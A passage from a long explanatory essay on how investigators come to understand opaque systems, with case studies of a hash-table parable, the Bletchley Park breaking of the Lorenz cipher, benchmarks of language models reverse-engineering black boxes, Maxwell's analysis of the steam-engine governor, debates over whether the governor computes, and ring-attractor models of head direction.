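Benson-Tilsen lists places where she might get the idea. She can study the data, for instance by looking for correlations between memory cells or running her own programs to see whether they leave similar traces. She can go through the ideas she already has, or combine them mechanically, which is slow but at least can't get stuck for ever. Other people might know the answer, though not in the case of the alien program. She could practise on easier puzzles that also demand new concepts. Or, as mathematicians often do, she could develop the theory of a neighbouring subject in the hope that it helps.

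He objects to the first approach because an investigator who works closely with data tends to keep an idea only if it soon improves her predictions. If she notices that one cell usually changes just after another, her predictions improve a little right away. But suppose she guesses that the program computes where to store each item from the item itself. This is most of the idea behind a hash table, but she can't use it to predict anything until she also knows the rule, the size of the table and how the program handles collisions. She would probably drop the idea and go on collecting correlations.

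He prefers that the investigator stop studying the alien computer's memory and instead program a computer to do something valuable, such as running a large business or supporting a scientific project. As a hint, he supposes that by the year 3000 people will know the aliens' data structure and call it a "J-tree", although nobody will ever have worked out the alien computer. They will have invented J-trees themselves, because they build computers and J-trees are useful.

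Benson-Tilsen wants advice that points her towards the right kind of work but leaves the inventing to her. He compares this to a person who has seen a calculator, then does something else that requires addition, and so comes to understand much of what happens inside the calculator. "Do difficult things" would be too vague to help. Telling her to write a program that applies a slow calculation to a long list full of duplicates would nearly give the answer away, since she would want a quick way to check whether she had already dealt with an item.

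The advice assumes that the aliens and the investigator face similar problems. If some operation were efficient on alien hardware but not on human computers, the aliens might rely on structures that no human programmer would have a reason to invent. Benson-Tilsen says only that we can assume, to some extent, that J-trees are natural for anyone who works with computers. He also points out another gap. The investigator could have an automated search write the useful program for her, and the result might contain a hash table without her ever learning what one is. People who train neural networks are in much the same position.

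He would not accept good predictions alone as proof that she understood. He suggests three other signs: she can build a hash table from scratch without the records; she can use the idea elsewhere, for instance to recognise a hash table built quite differently; and she can explain it in a few paragraphs to someone who can then make the predictions too.

Benson-Tilsen still accepts that studying the data would work in the very long run. He says someone who studied football and insisted on ever more accurate predictions would eventually have to discover quantum mechanics, though there are much faster ways to discover it. He also says research on language as a route to understanding minds might deserve a high place in a 300-year plan but not in a 30-year one. He claims that, in practice, understanding requires the concept. He supports this with an argument about how people search, but has no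 measurements of how long either route takes.

### Physics as the alien computer

Dmitry Vaintrob liked the parable but agreed with only about half of it. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, he replied that people have already worked out one extremely alien machine, the physical world, mostly by making measurements and patching theories. Deep thought helped, but he believed outsiders romanticize its role in physics.

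Vaintrob's example is quantum theory. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. Over the next 25 years, physicists combined measurements with improvised rules about which orbits were allowed inside an atom. They admitted that the rules made no sense when examined closely, but the rules agreed with many experiments. The calculations involved a table of numbers. In Vaintrob's account, Werner Heisenberg and Arnold Sommerfeld turned this table into a matrix, a grid of numbers with its own rules of arithmetic, and noticed that it described some other measurements better. Heisenberg then found that a matrix of complex numbers, treated as a description of how a system changes over time, could explain many of the scattered results together. Physicists took longer to develop ideas about what a measurement is.

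Vaintrob calls his own understanding of this "somewhat cartoonish", and one detail needs correcting. It was Max Born who recognised that Heisenberg's tables followed the rules of matrix multiplication, which mathematicians had worked out in the nineteenth century for other reasons. The physicists got most of the way to the new theory with data and makeshift rules, but an important piece of it already existed in mathematics. That fits Benson-Tilsen's advice about neighbouring subjects.

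The history still counts against his worry about prediction. Physicists kept the old quantum rules because they were useful for prediction, and the rules led them to a better theory instead of keeping them stuck with a worse one. Vaintrob thinks this is typical. Physicists can learn relativity or quantum mechanics first, or start from waves or from particles, and they tend to reach the same understanding. Rough ideas that explain slightly more than earlier ones are often useful even if they are wrong.

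Physics may be unusually easy, though. Benson-Tilsen's dialogue addresses this with the example of Michael Faraday, who could handle magnets and wires and try them in every arrangement. The laws of electromagnetism were hidden in what he saw, but much less thoroughly than a hash table is hidden in a computer's memory. Readers of Vaintrob's post suggested two more advantages. Physicists have practically unlimited data and can test a theory easily, so it matters little which theory they start with. Physics is also unusually compositional, meaning that people who understand the parts can usually work out how they behave together. By contrast, scientists understand single neurons quite well but not groups of them, and economists who understand two markets separately can be surprised by what happens when the markets interact.

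Someone in the same discussion answered that neural network researchers have even better access to data and tests than physicists do, although what they want to explain is more complicated. That seems fair about data and tests, but the problem of composition remains, as the hash table shows. An investigator who knows everything that has happened in slot 4 can say very little about slot 5 until she finds the rule that connects them. The example of physics also doesn't show that patching theories is quick. Many of the best physicists of the time took a quarter of a century to develop quantum mechanics, and nobody knows whether there was a shorter way.

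### A cipher machine nobody had seen

Benson-Tilsen describes the hash table as more or less encrypted in the memory. During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked out the structure of a machine from messages that were actually encrypted. In the summer of 1941, they began to study a new kind of radio traffic between Vienna and Athens. It came from a Lorenz cipher machine, which they named Tunny. Tiltman recounts in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution* that the codebreakers did not see one until after the German surrender, when two turned up in a field marshal's communications train.

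The machine enciphered teleprinter messages, in which each letter consists of five symbols, either dots or crosses. For every letter of the message it produced a key letter and added the two together, symbol by symbol. Two symbols that are the same add up to a dot, and two that differ add up to a cross. Tiltman gives the example of P plus O, which makes C:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
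| Message letter P | • | X | X | • | X |
| Key letter O | • | • | • | X | X |
| Cipher letter C | • | X | X | X | • |

Any letter added to itself gives five dots, which change nothing. The receiver could therefore recover P by adding O to C if his machine produced the same key.

This convenience is also the weakness of additive ciphers. If an operator sends two messages, M₁ and M₂, with the same key K, anyone who intercepts them can add the two cipher texts together:

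(M₁ + K) + (M₂ + K) = M₁ + M₂

The key has cancelled out, leaving the sum of two pieces of ordinary German. A codebreaker guesses a likely word in one message, subtracts it from the sum, and sees whether the result looks like part of the other message. Tutte gives an invented English example in *FISH and I*, his 1998 lecture on the work. Trying "LONDON" in one message produces "IMPENE" in the other. That suggests "IMPENETRABILITY", whose remaining letters give more of the first message.

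On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent a very long message twice with the same settings, retyping it by hand the second time. Differences in spacing, mistakes and corrections gradually put the two versions more than a hundred letters out of step. This made them much easier to read than two unrelated messages, because each one showed what came next in the other. John Tiltman, a senior codebreaker, separated them in about ten days. He then subtracted the message from the cipher text to get 3,976 consecutive letters of key.

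The Research Section at Bletchley now had a long sample of the machine's output and needed to work out what sort of machine could have produced it. They made no progress for about four months. Good, Michie and Timms blame a wrong hypothesis in their 1945 official report, *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (2015). The codebreakers treated the key as five parallel streams of dots and crosses, and assumed that each stream was the sum of two or more short patterns that repeated regularly. Each stream did combine two patterns, but only one repeated regularly.

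W. T. Tutte, a young mathematician, then received a copy of the key and instructions to see what he could do. He had learned at a cryptographic school in London to write out a text in rows of a chosen length and look for repeats. A pattern that repeats every three symbols shows why the length matters:

| Rows of four | Rows of three |
|---|---|
| X X • X | X X • |
| X • X X | X X • |
| • X X • | X X • |

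The repeats line up in columns when the rows are three long. In rows of four, they shift one place to the left with each row, forming diagonals.

To choose a row length, Tutte used the twelve letters that each operator sent before his message, which the codebreakers took to be the starting positions of twelve wheels. Eleven of the letters seemed to have 25 possible values and the last only 23, so he multiplied the two numbers and wrote out the first stream in seven rows of 575. He had little faith in the method but thought it best to look busy. The columns showed nothing special, but there were many repeats along a diagonal, so he tried rows of 574 and found plenty of repeats in the columns. He then tried 41, a prime factor of 574, and got even better results. The machine evidently had a wheel with 41 positions that moved one place for each letter.

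When he removed that wheel's contribution, the remaining symbols were irregular, but neighbouring ones matched about three times in four. They came from a second wheel, with 43 positions, that sometimes moved on and sometimes stayed still. Its pauses are probably also why the repeats were visible. The second wheel might add only dots or only crosses for several letters at a time, so the first wheel's pattern showed through, either unchanged or with dots and crosses swapped.

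The rest of the Research Section joined in and found a similar pair of wheels behind each of the other four streams. Two more wheels, with 37 and 61 positions, controlled the five irregular wheels, which always moved or paused together. That made twelve wheels, as the opening letters had suggested. The wheels can stand in about 16 billion billion combinations of positions, so nobody could have found the structure by waiting for the whole key to repeat.

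Good and colleagues write that the codebreakers found the number 41 "almost accidentally". Tutte agreed that he had been lucky, but pointed out that he would have gone on to try the other four streams, and that the fifth had a wheel with 23 positions, a factor of 575. Then, he said, people would have credited him with pure analytic reasoning. The Germans' mistakes mattered more. Tutte named two, a key used twice for a very long message and badly chosen patterns on the irregular wheels, and thought that either one alone would have been safe. In March 1942 the codebreakers obtained about a thousand letters of excellent key from three messages sent with the same settings, and their method failed, because the Germans had corrected the patterns. (Alan Turing found a different method soon afterwards.)

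The codebreakers succeeded by measurement, nearly all of it passive, since they could not send the machine a message of their own. They passed the hardest of Benson-Tilsen's tests, because British engineers later built machines that did the same job. But they started with many of the right concepts. They knew that the signals hid messages in German and that such messages often began with the word for "serial number". They knew the international teleprinter code, and a fault one day in July, which turned "Heinrich" into "H/INRICH", confirmed that the Germans were using it. According to *The Lorenz Cipher*, Tiltman knew the Vernam system, an earlier way of enciphering teleprinter messages by addition. The codebreakers also knew that cipher machines had wheels, that wheels produce periods, and how to look for a period.

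They did not know the particular design, in which one set of wheels turned steadily and another sometimes paused. So Tutte's task was much easier than the one in the thought experiment, more like finding an unusual hash table when one already knows the ordinary kind. Even then, a slightly wrong idea about the wheels delayed a skilled team by several months.

Understanding a machine can mean knowing how it works or being able to use that knowledge. Tutte recalled that the codebreakers worked out the mechanism of another German cipher machine, which the British called Sturgeon, but could not think of a way to use what they knew to read its messages.

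### Language models as investigators

Researchers can now run this kind of investigation many times, with language models in place of Tutte. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave models three kinds of "black box", meaning a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden. The first was a short program that turned a list of numbers into a single number. The second was a rule for strings of letters, such as some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. The third was an equation from economics that determined which of two baskets of goods was worth more, and the model had to find the numbers in the equation.

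Their main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the passive condition, it was given between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples and asked to describe the rule. Its scores stopped improving at about 10 examples. For comparison, they ran Bayesian inference, a calculation that starts with a range of possible rules and gives more weight to those that fit the examples. On the programs and the letter strings, Bayesian inference did worse than GPT-4o at first, but it kept improving and overtook the model.

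The Bayesian method could use a hundred examples well because researchers had already given it a set of possible rules, so it never had to invent a new kind of rule. GPT-4o had no such set. Geng and colleagues examined 20 of its failures on each task. In 17 of the program failures, it read too much into the data and proposed needlessly complicated rules, while in 16 of the equation failures, it ignored available information.

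GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. It started with 10 examples, and its scores on all three tasks kept rising as it made up to 50 queries. Describing a hypothesis in its own way before querying raised its score on programs from 43.4 to 50.8 and on letter strings from 24.1 to 34.7. Having to write the hypothesis as code cut its score on programs to 19.2.

To test whether the chosen queries were simply more informative, Geng and colleagues gave them, with their answers, to a fresh copy of GPT-4o. It did worse than the copy that had chosen them. Llama 3.3, another model, gained little or nothing from GPT-4o's data compared with random examples, but improved when it chose its own queries. Psychologists have found the same in people. A query is most useful to whoever has the hypothesis it tests, which suggests that a complete record of someone else's experiments is less useful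 than it seems.

Newer models do much better on harder systems. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) hid 75 programs, some more than 400 lines long, that play games such as poker. A model watched a hidden program play, could write opponents to provoke revealing moves, and then had to write a program that behaved the same way. Twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the hidden one. In a comparison of four of these models, designing opponents improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but the average gain was close to zero for the two weaker models.

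*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the concept helps. The study gave AI agents 18 hidden circuits, including processors, an image decoder and a cipher. An agent could set the voltages on a circuit's input pins and read the outputs, but it could not see inside. It then had up to six hours to build a replacement out of logic gates that gave the right output on every clock cycle. In half of the 648 trials, the functional pins had anonymous names, while in the other half the agent was told what the circuit was for and what each pin did.

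Giving the agents the information made little difference. In each condition, 51 of the 324 replacements passed every test. The average score, based on the share of tests passed, was 28.3% without the information and 31.8% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the 18 circuits accounted for the whole gain.

One reason is that the agents often worked out the purpose themselves. In 183 of the 324 trials where they weren't told it, the agent named the exact type of circuit and used that knowledge, and in another 24 it recognised a broader class. GPT-6-Astra, for example, held one circuit's input constant and saw one nonzero result for every 1,024 samples. From this, and from sums and differences passing through the memory, it inferred that the circuit performed a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Being told a circuit's purpose tended to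 help most on the circuits that agents seldom recognised.

All 51 complete successes without the information came from trials in which the agent recognised at least the class of circuit. None of the other 117 trials succeeded. This seems to be good evidence that an agent needs the concept, though circuits that are easy to recognise may also be easier to rebuild. Recognition was often not enough, since only 44 of the 183 exact identifications led to a complete success. Many agents knew what the circuit did but got the timing wrong or missed a rare case. In one trial, the agent rebuilt a network circuit almost perfectly but failed 25 tests because it never tried the address 255.255.255.255, which the original treated differently.

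The agents that had to guess a circuit's purpose had encountered Fourier transforms and ciphers in training, so they did not lack the concept as Benson-Tilsen's investigator does. They may also have remembered some of the designs, which are public. Like Tutte, they had to work out which familiar ideas applied and how those ideas fitted together. To test the harder case, Gou and colleagues would need a circuit built on an idea that appears nowhere in the agents' training data.

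## The steam-engine governor: a machine explained without computation

Investigators needed ideas about symbols to understand the microprocessor, the imagined alien computer and the Lorenz machine because all three handle symbols. Many complex machines don't handle symbols at all, and philosophers' favourite example is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt introduced in 1788 to keep steam engines running at a steady speed. Anyone can watch every part of it move. Yet for decades engineers could not explain why some governors made their engines repeatedly speed up and slow down, and the idea that finally explained it had nothing to do with computing.

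### How a governor works

A steam engine in a mill might drive several looms, which need a fairly steady speed. Connecting another loom slows the engine, and a hotter fire speeds it up. A worker could open the throttle valve to let in more steam whenever the engine slowed, but he might react too late.

Watt's device has a vertical spindle, which the engine turns. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the throttle valve. The engine gets less steam and slows down. If the engine runs too slowly, the balls sink, the valve opens and more steam comes in. Engineers call this negative feedback because a change in speed sets off a loop of causes that opposes the change.

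The governor matches the steam to the load, with a small change in the engine's speed. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, explains why it cannot keep the speed constant, as textbooks often say it does. An extra loom needs extra steam for as long as it runs. The valve stays further open only if the arms stay lower, and the arms stay lower only if the engine runs slightly slower. Weinberger thinks that 150 years of mathematical analysis have neglected this. That seems too strong, since the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had noted the change in speed by 1868 and preferred to call such devices "moderators".

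The loop can also mislead someone who studies the machine by intervening on it. Suppose an investigator uses a second motor to hold the engine's speed fixed, then connects more looms. The arms and valve don't move, so she concludes that the load has no effect on the steam supply. Her readings are correct, but the load affects the steam supply only by changing the speed, which she has prevented. Someone who knew about feedback would have let the speed vary when testing the effect of the load.

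### The dancing governor

By 1868 about 75,000 steam engines in England alone had Watt governors, according to *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021). Engines often ran unsteadily and accidents were common, because engineers had no theory for adjusting the governor. *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations* (2025) recounts that the same regulator could work perfectly on one engine and cause violent swings in speed on another. Inventors kept producing new designs, such as Charles Porter's 1858 governor, whose small balls spun much faster. The astronomer George Airy, who wanted to turn telescopes smoothly, wrote an equation for a governor's motion in 1840 but could not solve it.

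Maxwell met the problem in the laboratory while he and the engineer Fleeming Jenkin were using a spinning coil to measure the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. The Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* shows the device that controlled the coil's speed. Adjusting the governor could make it regulate the speed more and more quickly, until it began what Maxwell, in *On Governors*, called "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

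A stronger correction can make the speed less steady because the parts are heavy and take time to move. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing out and the valve starts to close, but by the time the engine has slowed to the right speed, the balls are still high and the valve is still too far closed. The speed therefore falls too low, and the same delay then makes it rise too high. Whether these swings die out or grow depends on the proportions of the whole machine.

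In his 1868 paper, Maxwell found a way to tell which would happen. He considered only small disturbances to a steadily running machine, which let him replace every curved relationship with a straight line. The outward force on the balls, for example, grows with the square of the speed. If the speed rises from 100 to 101, its square rises from 10,000 to 10,201, while a straight line with the right slope gives 10,200. This step, called linearising, makes the equations solvable. Any disturbance is then a sum of parts that change over time as eˣᵗ, where t is time and x is a root of an equation that depends on the machine's weights, frictions and forces.

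Each real root corresponds to a part of the disturbance that fades if the root is negative and grows if it is positive. Complex roots come in pairs p ± q√−1, and each pair produces an oscillation whose size changes as eᵖᵗ. The governor is stable only if every real root, and the real part p of every complex pair, is negative. Maxwell remarked that inventors usually overlooked the oscillating part because they naturally thought about how the machine was meant to act.

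For several of the governors he studied, the equation was a cubic with positive coefficients:

x³ + ax² + bx + c = 0

The machine is stable exactly when ab is greater than c. If c equals ab, the left side factorises into (x + a)(x² + b), whose roots are −a and ±√−b. The pair ±√−b has no real part, so the oscillation neither grows nor fades. With positive coefficients, the machine can pass from stable to unstable only when c equals ab. All disturbances fade when c is very small, so they still fade as c increases, until it reaches ab.

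With a = 2 and b = 3, the boundary is at c = 6:

| c | Is ab greater than c? | Real part of the complex pair | Size of each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes, 6 > 4 | −0.17 | About half |
| 6 | Equal | 0 | The same |
| 8 | No, 6 < 8 | +0.12 | About one and a half times |

In Maxwell's equation for a governor designed by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, the strength of the brake affects only c, so raising c from 4 to 8 means doubling the brake's strength. Friction on the swinging piece raises both a and b. If this friction and the friction on the main shaft each contribute 1 to a, then increasing the friction on the swinging piece by half gives a = 2.5 and b = 3.5. Now ab is 8.75, which is more than 8, so the machine is stable even with the stronger brake.

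Adding friction, which engineers normally try to remove, could therefore stop a governor from dancing. For Jenkin's governor, Maxwell recommended hanging a weight in a thick liquid. He added that the drag of the lubricant was sometimes enough, which suggests that some governors had been stable by luck and that a better-made one might be less stable.

Maxwell worked out these conditions for governors by Jenkin, Thomson and Léon Foucault. A few years later, the Russian engineer Ivan Vyshnegradsky analysed Watt's governor together with its engine, in a style that *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System* describes as easier for engineers to follow. A linearised analysis can guarantee only that small disturbances die out. Vyshnegradsky conjectured that large disturbances would also die out in his model, and Kuznetsov and colleagues report that two Soviet scientists, Andronov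 and Maier, later proved him right. But a model with an extra motor to work the valve can have "hidden" oscillations, which start only after a large enough disturbance. Someone who tested such a machine only with small disturbances would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### Van Gelder's two governors

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to question whether minds are computers. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, he asked readers to imagine how a modern programmer might solve Watt's problem, and then to look at Watt's solution.

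| Imagined computational governor | Watt's governor |
|---|---|
| Measure the speed of the flywheel | The engine turns the spindle |
| Compare it with the desired speed, and start again if they agree | The balls move in or out until the forces on them balance |
| If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the valve | The linkage moves the valve whenever the arms move |
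| Move the valve and start again | Everything happens at once, without separate steps |

Van Gelder argued that the real governor calls for a different kind of explanation. Its arms obey this equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the acceleration of the arm's angle θ, measured from the vertical. The first term on the right is the outward push of the rotation, where ω is the engine's speed and n is the gearing between the engine and the spindle. The second is the pull of gravity g on an arm of length l, and the third is hinge friction, whose strength is r.

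When the arms are still, the acceleration and the friction term are both zero, so cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Half-metre arms settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute and at about 60 degrees when it makes 60. The engine has its own equation, which Weinberger writes as

I dω/dt = P₁ − P

where P₁ is the turning force from the steam, P is the opposing force from the load, and I is the inertia of the rotating parts. Because P₁ depends on the valve, and so on θ, each equation contains a quantity that the other one determines. Mathematicians call such equations coupled.

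The computational governor works by manipulating representations, such as a number that stands for the speed. Van Gelder denied that the real governor contains any. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, and he thought "stands for" was too simple a description of this relationship. He concluded that the governor does not compute, because it has no representations or steps. He did not think it had a mind, but he suggested that brains might work in a similar way. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) developed this idea into a general rival to the view that people are digital computers.

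The table's comparison is not entirely fair, because van Gelder designed the first column himself and included steps a programmer does not need, such as measuring the steam pressure. The University of Stuttgart's *The LEGO Watt Governor* describes a model that combines Watt's swinging arms with a program that runs in steps. A small computer reads the angle of the arms, subtracts it from a fixed number and multiplies the result by a constant to set the power of a motor. If the constant is too large, the model oscillates like a badly adjusted steam engine. The theory of feedback explains the oscillation in both machines, and having a computer in the loop makes little difference.

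### Does the angle represent the speed?

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the governor does contain a representation. He argued that the angle of the arms stands in for the speed because it carries information about the speed and the valve linkage uses the angle for that reason. The psychology blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) describes how this argument led someone who had praised van Gelder's view for years to suspect that Bechtel was right.

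If a hinge jams and the arms stick at 60 degrees while the engine slows, the valve stays nearly closed, just as it would if the engine were running fast. In Bechtel's terms, the arms now misrepresent the speed, which is a natural way to describe the fault. But the equations predict the same failure once someone fixes θ at 60 degrees, without any reference to representation. Van Gelder could also point out that the angle matches the speed only when the arms have settled. While they are dancing, which is when an engineer most needs an explanation, the angle lags behind and the same speed occurs at different angles. Even so, a lagging angle is still a reading of the speed, and Bechtel's description of the governor's normal work seems right to that extent.

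Even if Bechtel is right, it does not follow that the governor computes. Van Gelder argued that the governor does not compute because it does not represent anything, which assumes that all computation involves representation. Dewhurst notes that most experts accept this assumption, but he argues against it because he wants an objective account of computation. If Dewhurst is right, van Gelder needs a separate argument that the governor does not compute, even if its arms represent nothing.

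Other replies accept both kinds of description. In *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell held that a full account of cognition would need both dynamical and computational ideas, and that the important task was explaining how structures that process information can arise in a dynamical system. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer later provided an example by using simulated evolution to produce simple agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, and relearn it when the rule changed. The best-studied agent had three artificial neurons that obeyed coupled differential equations, much as the governor does. But just after each smell or reward, the neurons' activity fell into a few distinct clusters. The researchers treated each cluster as a state, and could then describe the agent as a small machine that switched between two routines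 depending on which smell currently meant food. The equations describe how the activity changes, and the list of states makes it easier to see what the agent has learned.

A computational description can be correct but not very useful. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, 2020) rewrites the governor's equations so that the device appears to predict the engine's behaviour and reduce its errors, as some neuroscientists say the brain does. The mathematics works, but the "model" of the engine exists only in an observer's description. If the governor counts as a predictor, then calling the brain a predictor explains less than it seemed to.

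### What computation adds to an explanation

If several descriptions can fit the same machine, philosophers need to say what a computational one adds. Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a computing mechanism has the function of manipulating states according to a rule that does not depend on what the states are made of. The number in the LEGO computer fits this account, because voltages, beads or marks on paper could all store it. Watt's arms do not fit it easily, because their function is to move a valve and their weight affects how they move it.

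David Kaplan and Carl Craver add that a model explains a mechanism only if its variables correspond to the mechanism's parts or activities and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations. The governor's equations meet this requirement, since θ is the angle of an actual arm and r is the friction in an actual hinge. On this account, the equations explain the governor because they describe how it works, and calling them a computation would not improve the explanation.

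On Frances Egan's account, a computational explanation identifies the mathematical function that a system computes, such as addition, and facts about the surroundings show why computing it is useful. For the governor, the function would take a speed and give the angle at which the arms settle, and it would be useful because the arms work a valve. This describes the governor's normal job quite well, but the formula for the settled angle does not include friction. Two governors that differ only in friction therefore compute the same function, even though one may run smoothly while the other oscillates. Someone could include friction by defining a function from the whole history of speeds to the whole history of angles, but that would only restate the equation of motion.

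Andrew Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, thinks philosophers can stop asking whether the brain really is a computer. Scientists often borrow tools from other subjects. They have applied the physics of fluids to traffic jams without supposing that traffic is a fluid, and hospital teams have copied Formula 1 pit crews to hand over patients after surgery. Neuroscientists can borrow from computer science in the same way, using its methods to ignore irrelevant physical detail, describe a process as a series of steps and build complicated operations from simple ones. These tools can produce a good explanation of the brain whether or not the brain meets some definition of a computer.

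Scientists can still be wrong on this view. A neuroscientist who matches the terms of her memory model to the strengths of connections between neurons is mistaken if those connections play no part in memory. Richmond expects the tools to work best on systems that design or natural selection has shaped to turn inputs into suitable outputs. Watt's governor is such a system, but it has hardly any intermediate steps to describe, so the tools add little. Richmond's view explains why computation helps so much with the 6502 and so little with the governor, without settling what each machine really is. It would not satisfy someone who wants to know which differences between the machines make the tools succeed with one and fail with the other, since that question leads back towards Piccinini's.

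Bishop and Nasuto (2026) go further in *From Maps to Metabolism*, arguing that computation is always a description that an observer applies to a system. The observer has to decide where the system ends, which physical differences count as different states and what the states stand for. They accept that Kaplan and Craver's requirement limits these choices, but deny that physical facts alone could settle them. They call treating the description as part of the machine an "abstraction fallacy", a phrase they take from Alexander Lerchner.

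Their main target is the claim that the right computation would be enough to produce consciousness. The argument is weaker against using computation to explain machines, because other explanations involve choices too. Maxwell ignored everything but small disturbances, and Vyshnegradsky left out dry friction. Engineers could still use their equations to predict which governors would keep oscillating, then check the answer by running the engine.

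### What engineers could do without the theory

Engineers built tens of thousands of governors before Maxwell's paper, and invented versions that used springs, brakes or pumped liquid in place of Watt's hanging balls. They therefore understood the governor well enough to rebuild it from different parts. They could also explain its normal operation. But they could not reliably predict which combination of engine and governor would oscillate, or explain why strengthening a governor could make it worse.

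Comparing good machines with bad ones would not have helped much, since a dancing governor, like Lazebnik's badly tuned radio, may have no broken part. Maxwell's theory showed which quantities to compare and how to measure them. To find how strongly Jenkin's governor responded to speed, for instance, an engineer would disconnect the brake, fix the movable wheel, run the machine at two levels of driving power, and divide the difference in power by the difference in speed. Engineers could have taken these readings long before 1868, but they had no reason to.

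Measurement might also have led to the same result. A patient engineer could have tried many settings, noticed that friction helped and drawn up a table of safe combinations. But 80 years passed between Watt's governor and Maxwell's condition, and Maxwell reached it by applying existing mechanics and algebra to a fault he had seen. This supports the claim that the concept is required in practice. It is less clear how much his paper helped people who ran engines, since most readers found it too difficult and it attracted little attention until the mathematician Norbert Wiener publicised it in 1948.

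The engineers lacked the concept of feedback-loop stability, and looking for a computation in the governor would not have helped them stop its oscillations. Their problem shows that people can build a machine, use it and explain how it normally works, yet still need a new idea to explain why it fails.

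## The fly's sense of direction: a circuit predicted before it was found

The theory of the governor came long after the machine, but theorists described a circuit for the sense of direction before anyone had seen one in any brain. In the 1990s, a few of them described how a circuit of neurons could store the direction an animal faces and update it as the animal turns. They had rats in mind, but about twenty years later, neuroscientists found such a circuit in the fruit fly.

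### Compass cells in rats

In 1984 James Ranck reported that some neurons in a rat's brain fire rapidly only when its head points in one direction. One of these head-direction cells might respond to north and another to south-east, and each typically fires across a range of about 90 degrees. A cell keeps the same direction wherever the rat stands, so it can't simply be reacting to the sight of a nearby object, whose bearing changes as the rat walks around. Researchers also ruled out the earth's magnetic field as the cue.

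*A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, published by Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues in 1995, listed other facts an explanation had to cover. The cells keep working for a while in the dark, though their preferred directions slowly drift. They still respond to some degree when the rat is turned in the dark, so they probably receive signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. And when one cell's preferred direction shifted, that of any other head-direction cell recorded at the same time shifted by the same amount, as if they were all marks on a single dial.

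Skaggs and colleagues therefore imagined the cells in a circle, in order of preferred direction. They drew the circle for convenience and said that it did not show where the cells lie in the brain. Each cell excites its neighbours on the circle and inhibits the cells further away. A cluster of active cells, or "bump", keeps itself active and suppresses the rest, so only one can survive. The connections follow the same pattern all the way round, so the bump can stay anywhere on the circle, and its position stores the direction. Mathematicians call a state that a system settles into an attractor, and this kind of network became known as a ring attractor.

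To move the bump, the model has two more sets of cells, one for right turns and one for left turns. Each of these rotation cells receives signals from the head-direction cell at its own place on the circle and from the balance organs, and it fires only when it gets both. When the rat turns right, the right-turn cells at the bump's current position start firing and excite the head-direction cells just to the right, more strongly if the turn is faster. The bump moves to the right, the right-turn cells at its new position start firing, and the process repeats until the rat stops turning.

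### Adding up a turn

A simplified version of the model updates each cell in steps:

rᵢ(new) = f( Σⱼ w(θᵢ − θⱼ) rⱼ + v sᵢ )

Here rᵢ is the activity of the head-direction cell that prefers the direction θᵢ, and Σⱼ adds up the signals that cell gets from all the head-direction cells. The weight w is positive between cells that prefer similar directions and negative between cells that prefer opposite ones. The last term is the signal from the rotation cells. Its strength v grows with turning speed, and sᵢ is the activity of a cell a fixed distance back along the ring. The function f keeps the activity from growing without limit.

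Suppose there are eight cells, 45 degrees apart, and w is a quarter of the cosine of the angle between two cells. The table gives each cell's activity relative to the average, so a negative number means the cell is quieter than average. The rotation cells pass on a copy of the bump, moved two places clockwise, and v is 0.1.

| Cell | N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
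| Bump at north | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Moved copy | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Bump plus a tenth of the copy | 1 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.64 | −1 | −0.78 | −0.10 | 0.64 |

If the rat keeps still, v is zero and the top row stays the same. The north cell, for example, gets 0.25 from itself, 0.25 from its two neighbours together, and 0.5 from the three southern cells, since a negative weight times a negative activity is positive. The total is 1, as before.

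If the rat is turning, the bottom row shows the result. North-east is now more active than north-west, and a smooth curve through the eight values peaks 5.7 degrees clockwise of north, the angle whose tangent is 0.1. Ten such steps move the bump 57 degrees. If the rat then turns back at half the speed for four steps, the bump moves back about 11 degrees and ends at 46, almost exactly north-east. No cell stores the separate turns, and the position of the bump is their running total. Errors add up in the same way. If v were a tenth too large, the first ten steps would move the bump 63 degrees instead of 57, which is why a compass of this kind has to drift in the dark.

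Landmarks correct the drift. Skaggs and colleagues added visual cells, each of which responds to a particular feature at a particular angle from the rat's nose. A visual cell's connection to a head-direction cell strengthens when both are active and weakens when the visual cell fires while the head-direction cell is quiet. A landmark that always lies in the same direction therefore gains control over the bump. This agrees with an experiment in which a white card on the wall had less control over the head-direction cells of rats that the experimenters had disoriented before each training session.

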